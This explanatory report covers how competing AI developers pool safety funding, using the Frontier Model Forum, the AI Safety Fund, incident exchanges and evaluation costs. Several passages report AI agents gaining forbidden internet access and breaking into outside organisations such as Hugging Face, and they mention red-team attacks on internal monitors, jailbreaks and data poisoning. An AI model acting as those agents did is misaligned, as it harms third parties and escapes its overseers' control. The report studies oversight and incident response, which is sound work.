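# Shared safety budgets among AI developers: how to fund them, handle surpluses and control the spending

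## What AI developers fund together today

A shared safety budget is money or other resources, such as computing credits and staff time, that competing AI developers pool for safety work that benefits all of them. These developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each has its own safety staff, but they jointly fund some work, mainly methods for testing models, research grants, and the exchange of information about threats and incidents. They pool the money through a consortium, whose members are the firms that pay into it.

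Anyone who sets up a shared safety budget has to decide what it pays for, how much each member owes, what happens to leftover money, and who controls the spending. AI developers have only a few years' experience with this, and only with small sums, so much of the evidence on how pooled budgets work comes from older industries.

### Why firms that pay nothing still benefit

The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of 322 questions, with original micrographs and photographs, that measures how well a model can help someone fix problems in laboratory work on viruses. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built it with a grant from a fund that AI developers and philanthropists set up together. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can now use the dataset, according to the *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' main consortium. A developer that never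 paid into the fund can benefit from the test as much as one that did, without reducing its usefulness to anyone else. The payers could try to exclude outsiders, but that would defeat the purpose. If they are worried that some model will help somebody grow a dangerous virus, they want every developer to run the test, perhaps especially those that contributed nothing.

Information about threats is a little different, because a consortium can send a warning only to its members. If one developer finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) that also works on rival models, a members-only warning gives outsiders a reason to join and pay. It also leaves the outsiders' models open to the attack, and an attacker who fails with one model can move on to the next. Members have to weigh the fees they could charge for the warning against the protection they would gain by sharing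 it more widely.

Incident response means containing, investigating and repairing harm after a model or its misuse has caused an incident, and many of those who benefit from it aren't developers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists four developers whose models broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, detected one of these intrusions itself, a week before OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. Google's model got into three companies in May, during a test of its hacking skills, but Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. By then Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed intrusions by their own models. Google had only a weak incentive to publish an early, frank account of what went wrong in May, because it would have embarrassed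 the company and most of the benefit would have gone to others.

Economists call it free-riding when someone benefits from work that others pay for while paying less than their share. If six developers would each gain $2 million from a test that costs $6 million to build, they could split the cost equally and each come out $1 million ahead. But no firm would build the test alone, and a firm that drops out while the other five go ahead still gains $2 million and pays nothing. If enough firms drop out for this reason, nobody builds the test.

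Pooling the money removes that difficulty but creates the opposite one, a common-pool problem, in which claimants overspend because each gets the full benefit of its own project but bears only part of the cost. For example, if the same six firms split every bill equally, one of them would favour a $6 million project worth $2 million to itself and nothing to the others, because its share of the bill would be $1 million. If the six trade votes until each has such a project, every firm pays $6 million and gets a benefit worth $2 million.

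Two further problems, surplus capture and funder influence, concern control of the money. A surplus is the money a consortium has left after covering its approved work and its reserve, which it keeps for incidents or a fall in income. Surplus capture means using that surplus to benefit members, staff or grantees instead of the purpose for which the consortium raised it. For instance, a consortium whose income has outgrown its work might raise its managers' salaries when it could have paid for more testing. Funder influence is the power that those who pay for an evaluation have over its subject, its findings or their publication. A developer has this power, even if it never uses it, when it hires an outside laboratory to test its model under a contract that lets the developer withhold the results.

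### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined its board. Its annual report lists six directors, one employee from each of these firms. Four of them hold policy or public-affairs posts at their companies.

To join, a firm must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record of safety, and has "clear intentions to contribute". The report does not specify how much a member must contribute, and it contains no fee scale or breakdown of income by member. If the six firms had supplied all of the latest year's revenue in equal shares, each would have paid half a million dollars, but this arrangement is only a guess.

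The Forum's three mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help firms, governments, academics and civil society share information. It concentrates on severe risks to the public, such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Most of its visible output is documents, including a taxonomy of biological safety tests, briefs on the thresholds at which a model should trigger extra safeguards, and technical reports on how to assess capabilities and on third-party assessment, in which another organisation checks a developer's work. Its group on biological risk brings together experts from inside and outside the firms every two months.

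Information-sharing is the part that individual firms could least do alone. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement which, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page sets out, covers three kinds of material:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (the planting of harmful examples in a model's training data);
- threats, meaning attempts to steal or tamper with models, and the people behind them;
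- capabilities of concern, such as help with weapons, offensive hacking, or a model's ability to act on its own.

An agreement like this needs little cash. Members mostly contribute a willingness to tell competitors about their own weak points, which doesn't appear in any accounts. The Forum published a progress update on the scheme in February 2026 and a brief on incident reporting and response in May, but the annual report describes neither a joint response team nor a joint fund for incidents.

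The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. Programmes took between 55% and 61% of spending in those two years, administration took between 35% and 42%, and fundraising and similar development costs took the rest. If the Forum spent all its revenue, its programmes cost between $1 million and $2 million a year. A high share for administration is normal in a very small organisation and isn't evidence of waste by itself. The Forum's report gives no total for spending, no balance sheet and no size for any reserve, so a reader can't tell whether the Forum has a surplus. The natural place to look for those figures is the annual return that US non-profits file with the tax authority.

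### The AI Safety Fund

The developers' joint research grants come from a separate pot, the AI Safety Fund, which dates from October 2023. The annual report puts its size at $12 million, while the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives "$10 million+". The Forum's four founding members paid into it, along with four philanthropic backers: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Neither document separates the companies' money from the philanthropists', so the developers' share is known only to be below $12 million.

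A first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients for biosafety tests, methods of assessing dangerous capabilities and ways to detect deceptive behaviour by models. A second round, in November 2025, gave just over $5.2 million to 11 recipients and added cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content to the subjects. The average grant was about $330,000 in the first round and $470,000 in the second, enough for a small team to build a benchmark. One grantee, Nemesys Insights, produced about 1,000 prompts that test whether a model would help someone through the stages of a bacterial attack. At the time of the annual report, it was still withholding them pending a review of whether publication would be hazardous. Some shared safety work can't be published openly, so somebody has to decide who gets access.

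After the two rounds, at most $2.8 million of the $12 million remains, before running costs. According to the executive director's letter in the annual report, more than $10 million has already been allocated, so less than $2 million may remain. The Forum intends to spend the remainder on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that address urgent bottlenecks. Neither document announces new contributions. The remaining money isn't a surplus in the sense above, because it has a purpose even though it has no grantee yet, and there would be little to capture anyway.

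Control of the fund has changed more than its size. The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, ran it at first. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the management. The second round of grants, some of them for tests of frontier models, therefore came from a body whose board consists of employees of the companies that make those models. No evidence has emerged that the board steered a grant, and nobody seems to have planned the change. The separation between funders and grant-making depended on one outside organisation, and when it closed, the member companies' own consortium took over by default. A founding document that names a second independent manager would avoid this at almost no cost.

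### A standards body and a White House accord

In the autumn of 2026 the developers began to discuss a larger joint project, a US organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had called for it in July. He modelled it on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it, Anthropic and Google were working on the idea, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

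Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the plan, that the companies meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. The group's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the firms had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The body would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors. As of early December 2026, no company or major news organisation appears to have confirmed a launch.

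Almost nothing has been published about its funding. Hassabis wrote in July that the money "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry", to pay for technical talent and the computing needed for large-scale tests. This is the closest thing to a public funding plan, and it includes no budget, fees or contribution base (the quantity, such as revenue or number of models, used to calculate each member's payment).

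The cost also depends on whether the authority will test models itself, which the founders hadn't decided in September. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese-language summary of The Information's story, reports that the working group was still debating the question. Some members doubted that the US government's testing centre had enough resources to do the testing. A body that runs its own tests needs engineers, secure facilities and a great deal of computing, while one that only writes standards could operate on a budget close to the Forum's.

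Membership was also undecided. The working group didn't expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round of assessments, although their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. A narrow membership would leave three companies paying for standards that everyone else can use. It also feeds complaints from firms that fear rules written by their larger rivals. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Both objections could be valid, since an outsider may save on fees and still be disadvantaged by standards that suit the incumbents.

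The accord that AI companies reached with the White House in September 2026 is further along but involves less sharing. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes it as voluntary. CNA reported that officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set dates. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that keep models from entering systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and each "will aim to have" an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

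CNA's report doesn't mention who pays. The wording suggests that each company will hire, and so presumably pay, its own auditor. If so, the accord creates six separate bills and no shared budget. Each firm would also choose its own auditor, which is the usual way funders get a chance to exert influence. The auditors will all need methods for judging whether a model is safe, and unless those methods are funded jointly, the companies may pay for much the same work six times.

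BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes the Paris call for AI safety and security, an international pledge from November 2026. Ten developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google and Meta had not signed. The article doesn't mention any funding for these promises either.

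### The pooled money beside the firms' own

OpenAI put its annualised revenue for 2025 (roughly a recent month's sales times twelve) at over $20 billion. Anthropic's figures are more reliable because they come from the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reproduces the main numbers. The full-year figure is the most reliable of them, since US rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus but allow unaudited half-year ones.

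| Amount | Size | The Forum's $3 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, annualised revenue for 2025 | over $20 billion | about 0.015% |
| Anthropic, revenue in 2025 | $4.585 billion | about 0.065% |
| Anthropic, revenue in the first half of 2026 | $16.286 billion | about 0.018% |
| Anthropic, computing and infrastructure costs in the first half of 2026 | $8.945 billion | about 0.034% |

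In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in about $90 million a day, which is the Forum's yearly revenue every 48 minutes. A more generous count of the pooled money doesn't help much. The Forum's revenue for both years plus the entire AI Safety Fund, philanthropists' share included, comes to $17 million, or less than 0.4% of what Anthropic alone earned in 2025. (This leaves out the hours that members' staff give to working groups, for which the Forum publishes no figure.)

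Developers spend far more on safety internally than they do together, though the amount is hard to state in dollars. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out steps that Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, was taking on its own. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, was moving more than 100 others, and had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), so the 100 or more still being moved are about 2% of its workforce. If each employee costs $500,000 a year, 100 people cost $50 million a year, more than sixteen times the Forum's revenue.

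In September Anthropic began to publish how it divides its computing, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The $8.9 billion in the prospectus covers service to customers as well as research, so the 6% can't be converted precisely into dollars. If research took only a tenth of that bill and the July week was typical, safety's share would be about $54 million in six months. OpenAI estimated in August that new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing load, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). The two percentages measure different things and shouldn't be compared. Both are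 the companies' own estimates, and each company decides for itself what counts as safety.

Lack of money may not be what limits joint funding. The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new ‘public good’ fund* describes a plan, subject to shareholders' approval, to commit 5% of Anthropic's shares to a fund for the public good. Those shares would be worth $75 billion to $100 billion on paper, at the valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion that press reports gave before the share sale. The fund would be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, and no other developer would pay into it. Its purposes would be broad enough to include the effects of AI on jobs.

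Developers have to fund much of their safety work internally, because nobody else can guard Anthropic's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or watch OpenAI's agents as they run. That work is expensive, but a firm has reason to increase its safety spending only while each extra dollar pays off for the firm itself, whatever the benefits to rivals and bystanders. Internal tests also differ between companies, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether one model is more dangerous than another, and each company decides whether to disclose its results. If an attacker tries four developers' models in turn, each developer sees only the evidence from its own model. Firms do publish some internal research that competitors can read, but they choose what to publish and when.

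A percentage of revenue shows what the developers could afford to contribute, but not how much the shared work requires. A test that six developers share costs about as much to build as a test for one, so a pooled budget might be enough at a small fraction of what the firms spend separately. $3 million a year seems unlikely to be enough if the shared work includes large-scale testing or a standing incident team, but no one can say so with confidence without pricing the work.

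## Decide what the shared budget pays for and estimate its cost

### What belongs in the pool

Work belongs in a shared budget if several developers would otherwise each pay to do the same thing, or if much of the benefit reaches firms that don't pay. Each developer should pay for any other work it needs, to avoid a common-pool problem.

Common test suites, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, meet both conditions. It is harder to decide whether the shared budget should cover third-party evaluation (testing by an outside organisation) when it concerns only one firm. OpenAI's rivals won't commission a test of its next model, so nobody duplicates the work, and the cost depends on how many models OpenAI builds. That suggests OpenAI should pay. But if it pays the evaluator directly, funder influence becomes a problem. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from Faculty, a business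 owned by the consultancy Accenture, would work inside the company at its expense. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic added that such funding should in the long term "come from pooled or government sources". The consortium could address both concerns by hiring the evaluator and charging the developer for each model tested.

One team can also examine several firms at once. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI agents, did this in the first half of 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and assessed the risks in a single report.

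Accrediting auditors easily passes the test, because one check of an auditor's competence serves every developer that might hire that auditor. But governments may take over accreditation. California's governor has signed a bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors, and a bill in the US House would have the Commerce Department accredit them, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026). Until it is clear who will accredit auditors, a consortium could pay for methods of judging them, which any later accreditor could adopt, and delay opening its own accreditation office.

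Nearly any open research grant meets the second condition, since everyone can read the results. This makes grants the easiest part of the budget to inflate, so members would do better to fix the sum in advance than to fund every grant that qualifies.

An exchange for incident reports belongs in the pool for the same reasons as a test suite. The pool should also fund a standing response team, because developers rarely all need emergency specialists in the same week and one team on call can serve several of them. It should cover the joint investigation after an incident, but the developer responsible should pay for its own clean-up. If the pool paid for those repairs, careful developers would subsidise careless ones, and each would have a little less reason to keep its agents contained.

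### Sharing, reporting and response

"Incident work" is too vague a heading for a budget. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treats the three activities in its title as separate tools and warns against designing one as if it were another. The table's entries on timing and purpose follow the Forum's paper, and the needs are partly inferred from its descriptions.

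| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | All the time, before harm occurs | After an event that crosses a set threshold | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight by an authority | Containment and repair |
| Staff | A small secretariat, plus engineers at each member | Compliance staff at the developer, analysts at the authority | Security, technical and legal teams, outside forensic specialists |
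| Systems | A secure channel that protects trade secrets | Common definitions and a secure way to file | Rehearsed playbooks, preserved logs, computing to search them |
| Legal cover | Antitrust compliance, limits on how recipients use the information | A law or agreement that sets the duty and the deadline | Counsel, and contracts that give outsiders access |

Sharing information costs little money but takes a lot of legal work. Competitors that exchange information need to stay within antitrust law, and they will keep quiet if a frank warning to a rival might lead to a fine. The Forum set up legal and technical arrangements for this before its members shared anything, and the agreement lets recipients use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it gives no examples, so outsiders can't check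 the claim.

Reporting usually goes one way, from a developer to a government body. Much of its cost depends on the threshold for reporting. If the definition is too broad, somebody has to read many trivial reports. A vague definition leads firms to interpret it differently, so nobody can compare the results. The Forum also points out that a body able to receive reports may be unable to act on them. That is a budgeting error as much as a design error, since a reporting portal costs far less than staff who can respond at any hour.

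### The SAFE exchange

The most detailed public proposal for a shared incident exchange came from outside the Forum. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on 4 August 2026. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat worked on it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). None of those five belongs to the Forum.

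SAFE would collect confidential reports of security incidents and near misses, notify affected organisations, look for recurring failures, and publish advice. It might also publish reusable tests and detection rules. The drafters cite NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, and they want a neutral governing body so that no vendor controls the findings. Participants would also have to keep detailed records of what went wrong, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

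According to Channel Dive, the draft also sets deadlines of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data, four business days for reporting an incident to the exchange, and 30 days for publishing a preliminary report, subject to some exceptions. SAFE therefore combines the Forum's first two categories, but the reports go to an industry body instead of a government.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and published preliminary findings on 21 July, which would have met both the four-day and the 30-day deadlines. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had seen agents getting forbidden internet access in late May. The people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't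 grasp its significance. If the late-May event counts as a near miss, OpenAI was about eight weeks late. Whoever runs the exchange will need staff who can decide when the deadlines start running.

The Linux Foundation's announcement gives no budget for any of this, and SAFE was still a draft open to comment in August. A consortium of developers should at least ask whether it could pay into SAFE before building a second exchange. The Forum's channel would still be useful for material that developers won't show to 120 organisations.

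### Evaluation costs recur and grow

Evaluation is a running cost. Every new model needs testing, and so does an old one when its developer gives it new tools. The computing bill is roughly

models × tasks × attempts per task × cost per attempt.

The number of attempts matters because agents don't behave the same way each time. The cost of an attempt rises with the length of the task, since an agent that works for a day uses far more computing than one that answers a question. If the number of models grows by half and the cost per attempt doubles, the bill triples, even if no tasks are added.

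The July incident gives an idea of the scale. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw, and its experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI hasn't given their cost. At an assumed $100 per attempt, 20,000 attempts would cost $2 million for one subject at one developer.

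People also have to build the tasks and read the results. METR's list of 2026 updates up to early November includes six reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, risk reports and monitoring systems. For one of them, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. METR did the same at OpenAI in October, which took two people three weeks.

METR's finances are probably the best public guide to what a serious evaluator costs. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to a tax filing reported by CNBC. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, for work that includes risk assessments, tests of monitoring systems and investigations of incidents. Donors may pay these commitments over several years. Spread over two or three years, $71 million would be $24 million to $36 million a year, roughly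 two to three times the 2024 figure. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC.

### What the attack on Hugging Face cost

Incident costs are irregular. A consortium may go a year without a serious incident and then have two in a month, and one can cost many times as much as another. No one has published the full cost of the attack on Hugging Face, but public reports show who worked on the response.

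| Who | Work | Published size | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Closed the flaws, rebuilt compromised machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists | No figure | Hugging Face, as far as is known |
| OpenAI | Searched over 7 billion logs | 3 million GPU hours by early August, probably worth about $7 million | OpenAI |
| CrowdStrike | Helped check OpenAI's account of the attack | No figure | Presumably OpenAI |
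| METR, with a contractor from Redwood Research | Studied the agents' behaviour independently | Three people, six days on site, about $400,000 in API credits | METR for the staff, OpenAI for the credits |

The $7 million figure comes from *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini asked three infrastructure experts to price the computing, and their estimates ranged from $4 million to $15 million. She notes that OpenAI may not have spent anything extra, because it could have diverted computing from research. Using the computing still had a cost, because the research had to wait, and OpenAI also delayed some of its largest training runs.

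Hugging Face had no part in causing the attack but seems to have borne its own costs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff worked around the clock. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported that the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, later asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power so that Hugging Face's users could build cyber defences. OpenAI had not publicly agreed when eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* appeared, and computing power would not cover overtime or forensic specialists anyway.

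The independent investigation was small compared with OpenAI's own. METR's team arrived on 29 July, ten days after OpenAI's security alert, for a two-day visit. It returned twice, to clear up questions about the data and to examine a fuller set of transcripts, and published on 26 August. It had about 1,300 transcripts to review and used AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, for much of the analysis. Some important matters, including OpenAI's planned fixes, were outside its scope. METR has acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

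Computing probably cost more than labour here. If each of the three investigators cost $400,000 a year and worked full-time for the four weeks between arrival and publication, their time cost about $100,000, a quarter of the value of the credits.

### How to count contributions in kind

Developers have plenty of computing, and some will want to pay their share with it instead of cash. Such in-kind contributions, which also include model access and staff time, can be very useful, but their value is easy to overstate.

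OpenAI's 3 million GPU hours were worth about $1.33 each on the low estimate, which assumes older chips, and $5 each on the high one. Valuing API credits is a bigger problem. Forlini cites a December 2025 report that OpenAI's margin on computing was 70%. If METR counted its $400,000 of credits at list price, and that margin applied, the credits cost OpenAI about $120,000 to supply. A consortium that accepted them at face value would take the full $400,000 off OpenAI's dues. Members also set their own list prices, so they could cut their dues by raising them.

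A safer rule is to value an in-kind contribution at the lower of what it cost the member to supply and what the consortium would have paid elsewhere. Access to a member's own model can't be bought elsewhere, so the consortium has to use the cost of supply. It should count only what it uses, because unused credits fund no safety work. An outside accountant can check the figures in confidence, since members won't want rivals to learn their computing costs. For staff on loan, salary and benefits are a reasonable measure.

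Even fairly priced credits can't pay for salaries, rent or lawyers. METR, which takes no money from AI companies, uses a significant amount of free computing from them but still depends on donations to pay its staff. Credits may also be useless when a response team most needs them. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Donated credits for those models would not have helped. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight model, which anybody can download, on its own machines. This also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company.

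### A first-year budget of $50 million

Suppose three developers form a consortium and each plans to release or substantially change four models in the first year. Every figure in this budget is invented, but readers can partly check the budget against the real costs above.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation staff | 40 people at $400,000 each | $16 million |
| Computing for evaluation | 12 models × 150 tasks × 10 attempts × $500 | $9 million |
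| New test suites, methods for judging auditors, research grants | Fixed sum | $5 million |
| **Evaluation** | | **$30 million** |
| Response staff | 15 people at $400,000 each | $6 million |
| Incident exchange and secure systems | Fixed sum | $2 million |
| Lawyers, and advance contracts with forensic firms | Fixed sum | $2 million |
| **Standing response** | | **$10 million** |
| **Expected incidents** | 2 a year at $5 million each | **$10 million** |
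| **Total** | | **$50 million** |

The $30 million for evaluation is in the middle of the yearly range implied by METR's new commitments, so it would fund an organisation of about METR's size. Even with only two incidents a year, responders need to be available at all hours, because incidents can happen outside working hours, as when the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. A week has 168 hours, and it takes about five people to keep one position staffed through nights, weekends and holidays, so fifteen responders can staff three positions.

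Members could sensibly contribute at most $9 million of the total, or 18%, as computing credits for evaluation. They might also provide a little of the incident money as credits, if safeguards didn't interfere with how responders used them. Members have to provide the other $41 million or so mainly in cash.

The $5 million per incident is the weakest estimate. It could pay for outside forensic work, independent investigators, some computing and some help for victims, but not for the responsible developer's search of its own logs. OpenAI's search alone would have used $7 million of the $10 million by early August. If the members want the pool to cover such searches, they need to budget much more.

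The number of incidents will also vary widely around the average of two a year. If incidents occur independently at that rate, the chance of three or more in a year is 1 − e⁻²(1 + 2 + 2), or about 32%, and the chance of none is about 14%. So the incident line would fall short in nearly one year in three, even if every incident cost exactly $5 million. Real incidents probably cluster more than this. For example, Anthropic found three intrusions by its own models when it looked for them after the Hugging Face attack, according to Forlini. Members need a reserve for years with more incidents than average, and its size is a separate decision.

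If the members set the evaluation budget too low, the accounts may not show it, because a consortium with a fixed budget will usually cut the work to fit the money. It might drop the longest tasks, deliver results after a model's release, or run three attempts per task instead of the planned ten. If a model does something dangerous in one attempt out of ten, that last cut lowers the chance of catching it at least once from 65% to 27%.

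Members can watch for this by tracking the share of models that complete the full set of tests before release and the number of attempts per task. For incidents, they can track how long outside investigators wait for access and how many hours evaluation staff lose to emergencies. METR's wait of ten days after the alert is a starting point for the first measure. Suppose a third incident takes ten evaluators off testing for two months. The consortium pays no extra salaries, but it loses 20 person-months of testing, worth about $670,000 at the budget's rate, and the models due for release then get less scrutiny.

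## Set each member's contribution so that it keeps pace with revenue

The $50 million budget doesn't settle how three members would divide the bill or how their shares would change as they grow. They have to choose a contribution base, which mostly determines who pays, and then a method for turning it into payments, which determines whether the consortium collects too much, too little or about enough.

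### Which contribution base to choose

Any measure used to calculate contributions gives firms some reason to lower their own figure, by changing either what they do or how they report it.

| Base | What it rewards | How a firm can shrink it on paper | Loss-making firms | Conglomerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal dues | Size, since a bigger firm pays no more | Enter two laboratories as one member | Pay in full | Need no separate AI figures |
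| Revenue | Giving AI away or bundling it with other products | Book AI sales under another division, or record only its own cut of sales through a partner | Pay | Must estimate AI's part of bundled products |
| Profit | Heavy spending, including on larger models | Bring costs forward, or load group overheads onto the AI unit | Pay nothing | Can choose where shared costs fall |
| Capital spending | Renting computing instead of owning it | Lease data centres, or label them as general cloud capacity | Pay if they build | Must separate AI from warehouses and other data centres |
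| Training compute | Smaller or more efficient training runs | Count only the final run and leave out experiments and later tuning | Pay | Need no separate AI accounts |
| Models evaluated | Fewer releases and fewer tests | Call a new model an update | Pay | Need no separate AI accounts |
| Assessed risk | Caution, or the appearance of it | Keep incidents and capabilities from the assessor | Pay | Need no separate AI accounts |

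Equal dues are the simplest arrangement because nobody has to measure revenue, and they work while the sums are small. If members A, B and C have revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion and split $50 million equally, each pays $16.7 million. That is 0.03% of A's revenue and 0.17% of C's, which C can afford. But a fourth developer with revenue of $500 million would owe a quarter of the $50 million, or 2.5% of its revenue, and would probably stay out.

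Revenue is probably the best main basis for contributions. Large firms already have it audited, it rises with a firm's ability to pay, and few firms would turn away a customer to save a fraction of a percent in dues. Revenue works badly for developers that release models that need testing but earn little from AI directly. A conglomerate can put a model into a search engine or an office suite without charging separately for it, and a developer of open models may give them away.

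Members could ask an outside accountant to certify each firm's AI revenue under a common definition. For a model built into another product, the accountant could multiply the model's usage by the price the firm charges outside customers, less a standard bulk discount. The estimate would be rough, but it would prevent a conglomerate from reporting almost no AI revenue.

The effect of a wrong figure depends on how the consortium collects the money. Suppose B, a conglomerate, reports $10 billion of AI revenue when the true figure is $30 billion. If the consortium divides a fixed $50 million in proportion to revenue, B's payment drops from $15 million to $6.25 million, and A and C have to pay the missing $8.75 million. That gives them a strong reason to insist on an audit. If each member instead pays 0.05% of its revenue, B's rivals pay nothing extra and the consortium collects $10 million less.

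Members can also learn about one another's revenue from their own shares. If C has revenue of $10 billion and a share of 10%, it can work out that A and B take in $90 billion together. Privately held firms and antitrust lawyers may object to this. Basing shares on audited figures from the previous year makes the information less sensitive.

Basing contributions on profit would be worse. Anthropic's prospectus shows large losses alongside its surge in revenue, so one of the biggest developers might pay nothing. The EU's supervisory fee for large online platforms has the same weakness. According to Social Media Today, a platform that records a loss pays nothing even if it has the most users. A developer could also eliminate its profit by training a larger model, which would add to the testing that the pool has to fund.

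Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, probably tracks the model's abilities more closely than revenue does. But developers treat it as a trade secret, and outsiders can't easily check it. Developers would also have to agree on which experiments count, and on how to treat the compute a model uses after training, when it works on a problem for hours.

A charge for each model evaluated works well for the computing part of the budget. In the budget above, the computing for one model costs 150 × 10 × $500, or $750,000. If A, B and C each submit four models, each pays $3 million for computing, and they can divide the other $41 million by revenue. The totals are $27.6 million for A, $15.3 million for B and $7.1 million for C, compared with $30 million, $15 million and $5 million if they divided the whole budget by revenue. A developer that gives its models away would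 still pay for their tests. The charge gives firms a reason to submit fewer models, but $750,000 is a small deterrent to a company with billions in revenue. Charging the whole budget this way would cost over $4 million per model, and members would argue much harder about what counts as a new model.

Basing dues on assessed risk is attractive because the developers that create the most danger would pay the most, but members would dispute every rating because it would affect what they owe. If reporting an incident raised a firm's dues, the firm would have a reason not to report it, and the incident exchange funded from the same budget would get fewer reports. A consortium should probably wait to base dues on risk until it has a measure that members can't easily influence.

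Contributions could also be based on company value. Anthropic's planned public-benefit fund starts with 5% of the company's shares. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline, according to The Business Times. If the board did so after one such rise, the fund would hold 7% of a company worth 50% more, so its stake would be worth 2.1 times the original. But the increases are optional, and a shared budget can't be planned around money that a member may decide not to give. Private companies' valuations also change mainly when they raise money, and partly reflect investors' moods.

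### A percentage of capital spending

The most specific public proposal for AI developers bases contributions on capital spending. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, July 2025) suggests that leading companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending "related to general-purpose AI development" into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Philanthropists could also contribute. The article puts the contribution at about $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. It defends the amount by comparing it to the average audit fees of the large American companies in the S&P 500.

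The one real advantage of capital spending over revenue is that it comes earlier. A company pays for a data centre before it trains a model there, and earns revenue from the model later still. A levy on construction would therefore bring in money while evaluators still had time to prepare. Koivula and Tlaie also wanted the fund to grow automatically as development speeds up, which tends to raise evaluation costs.

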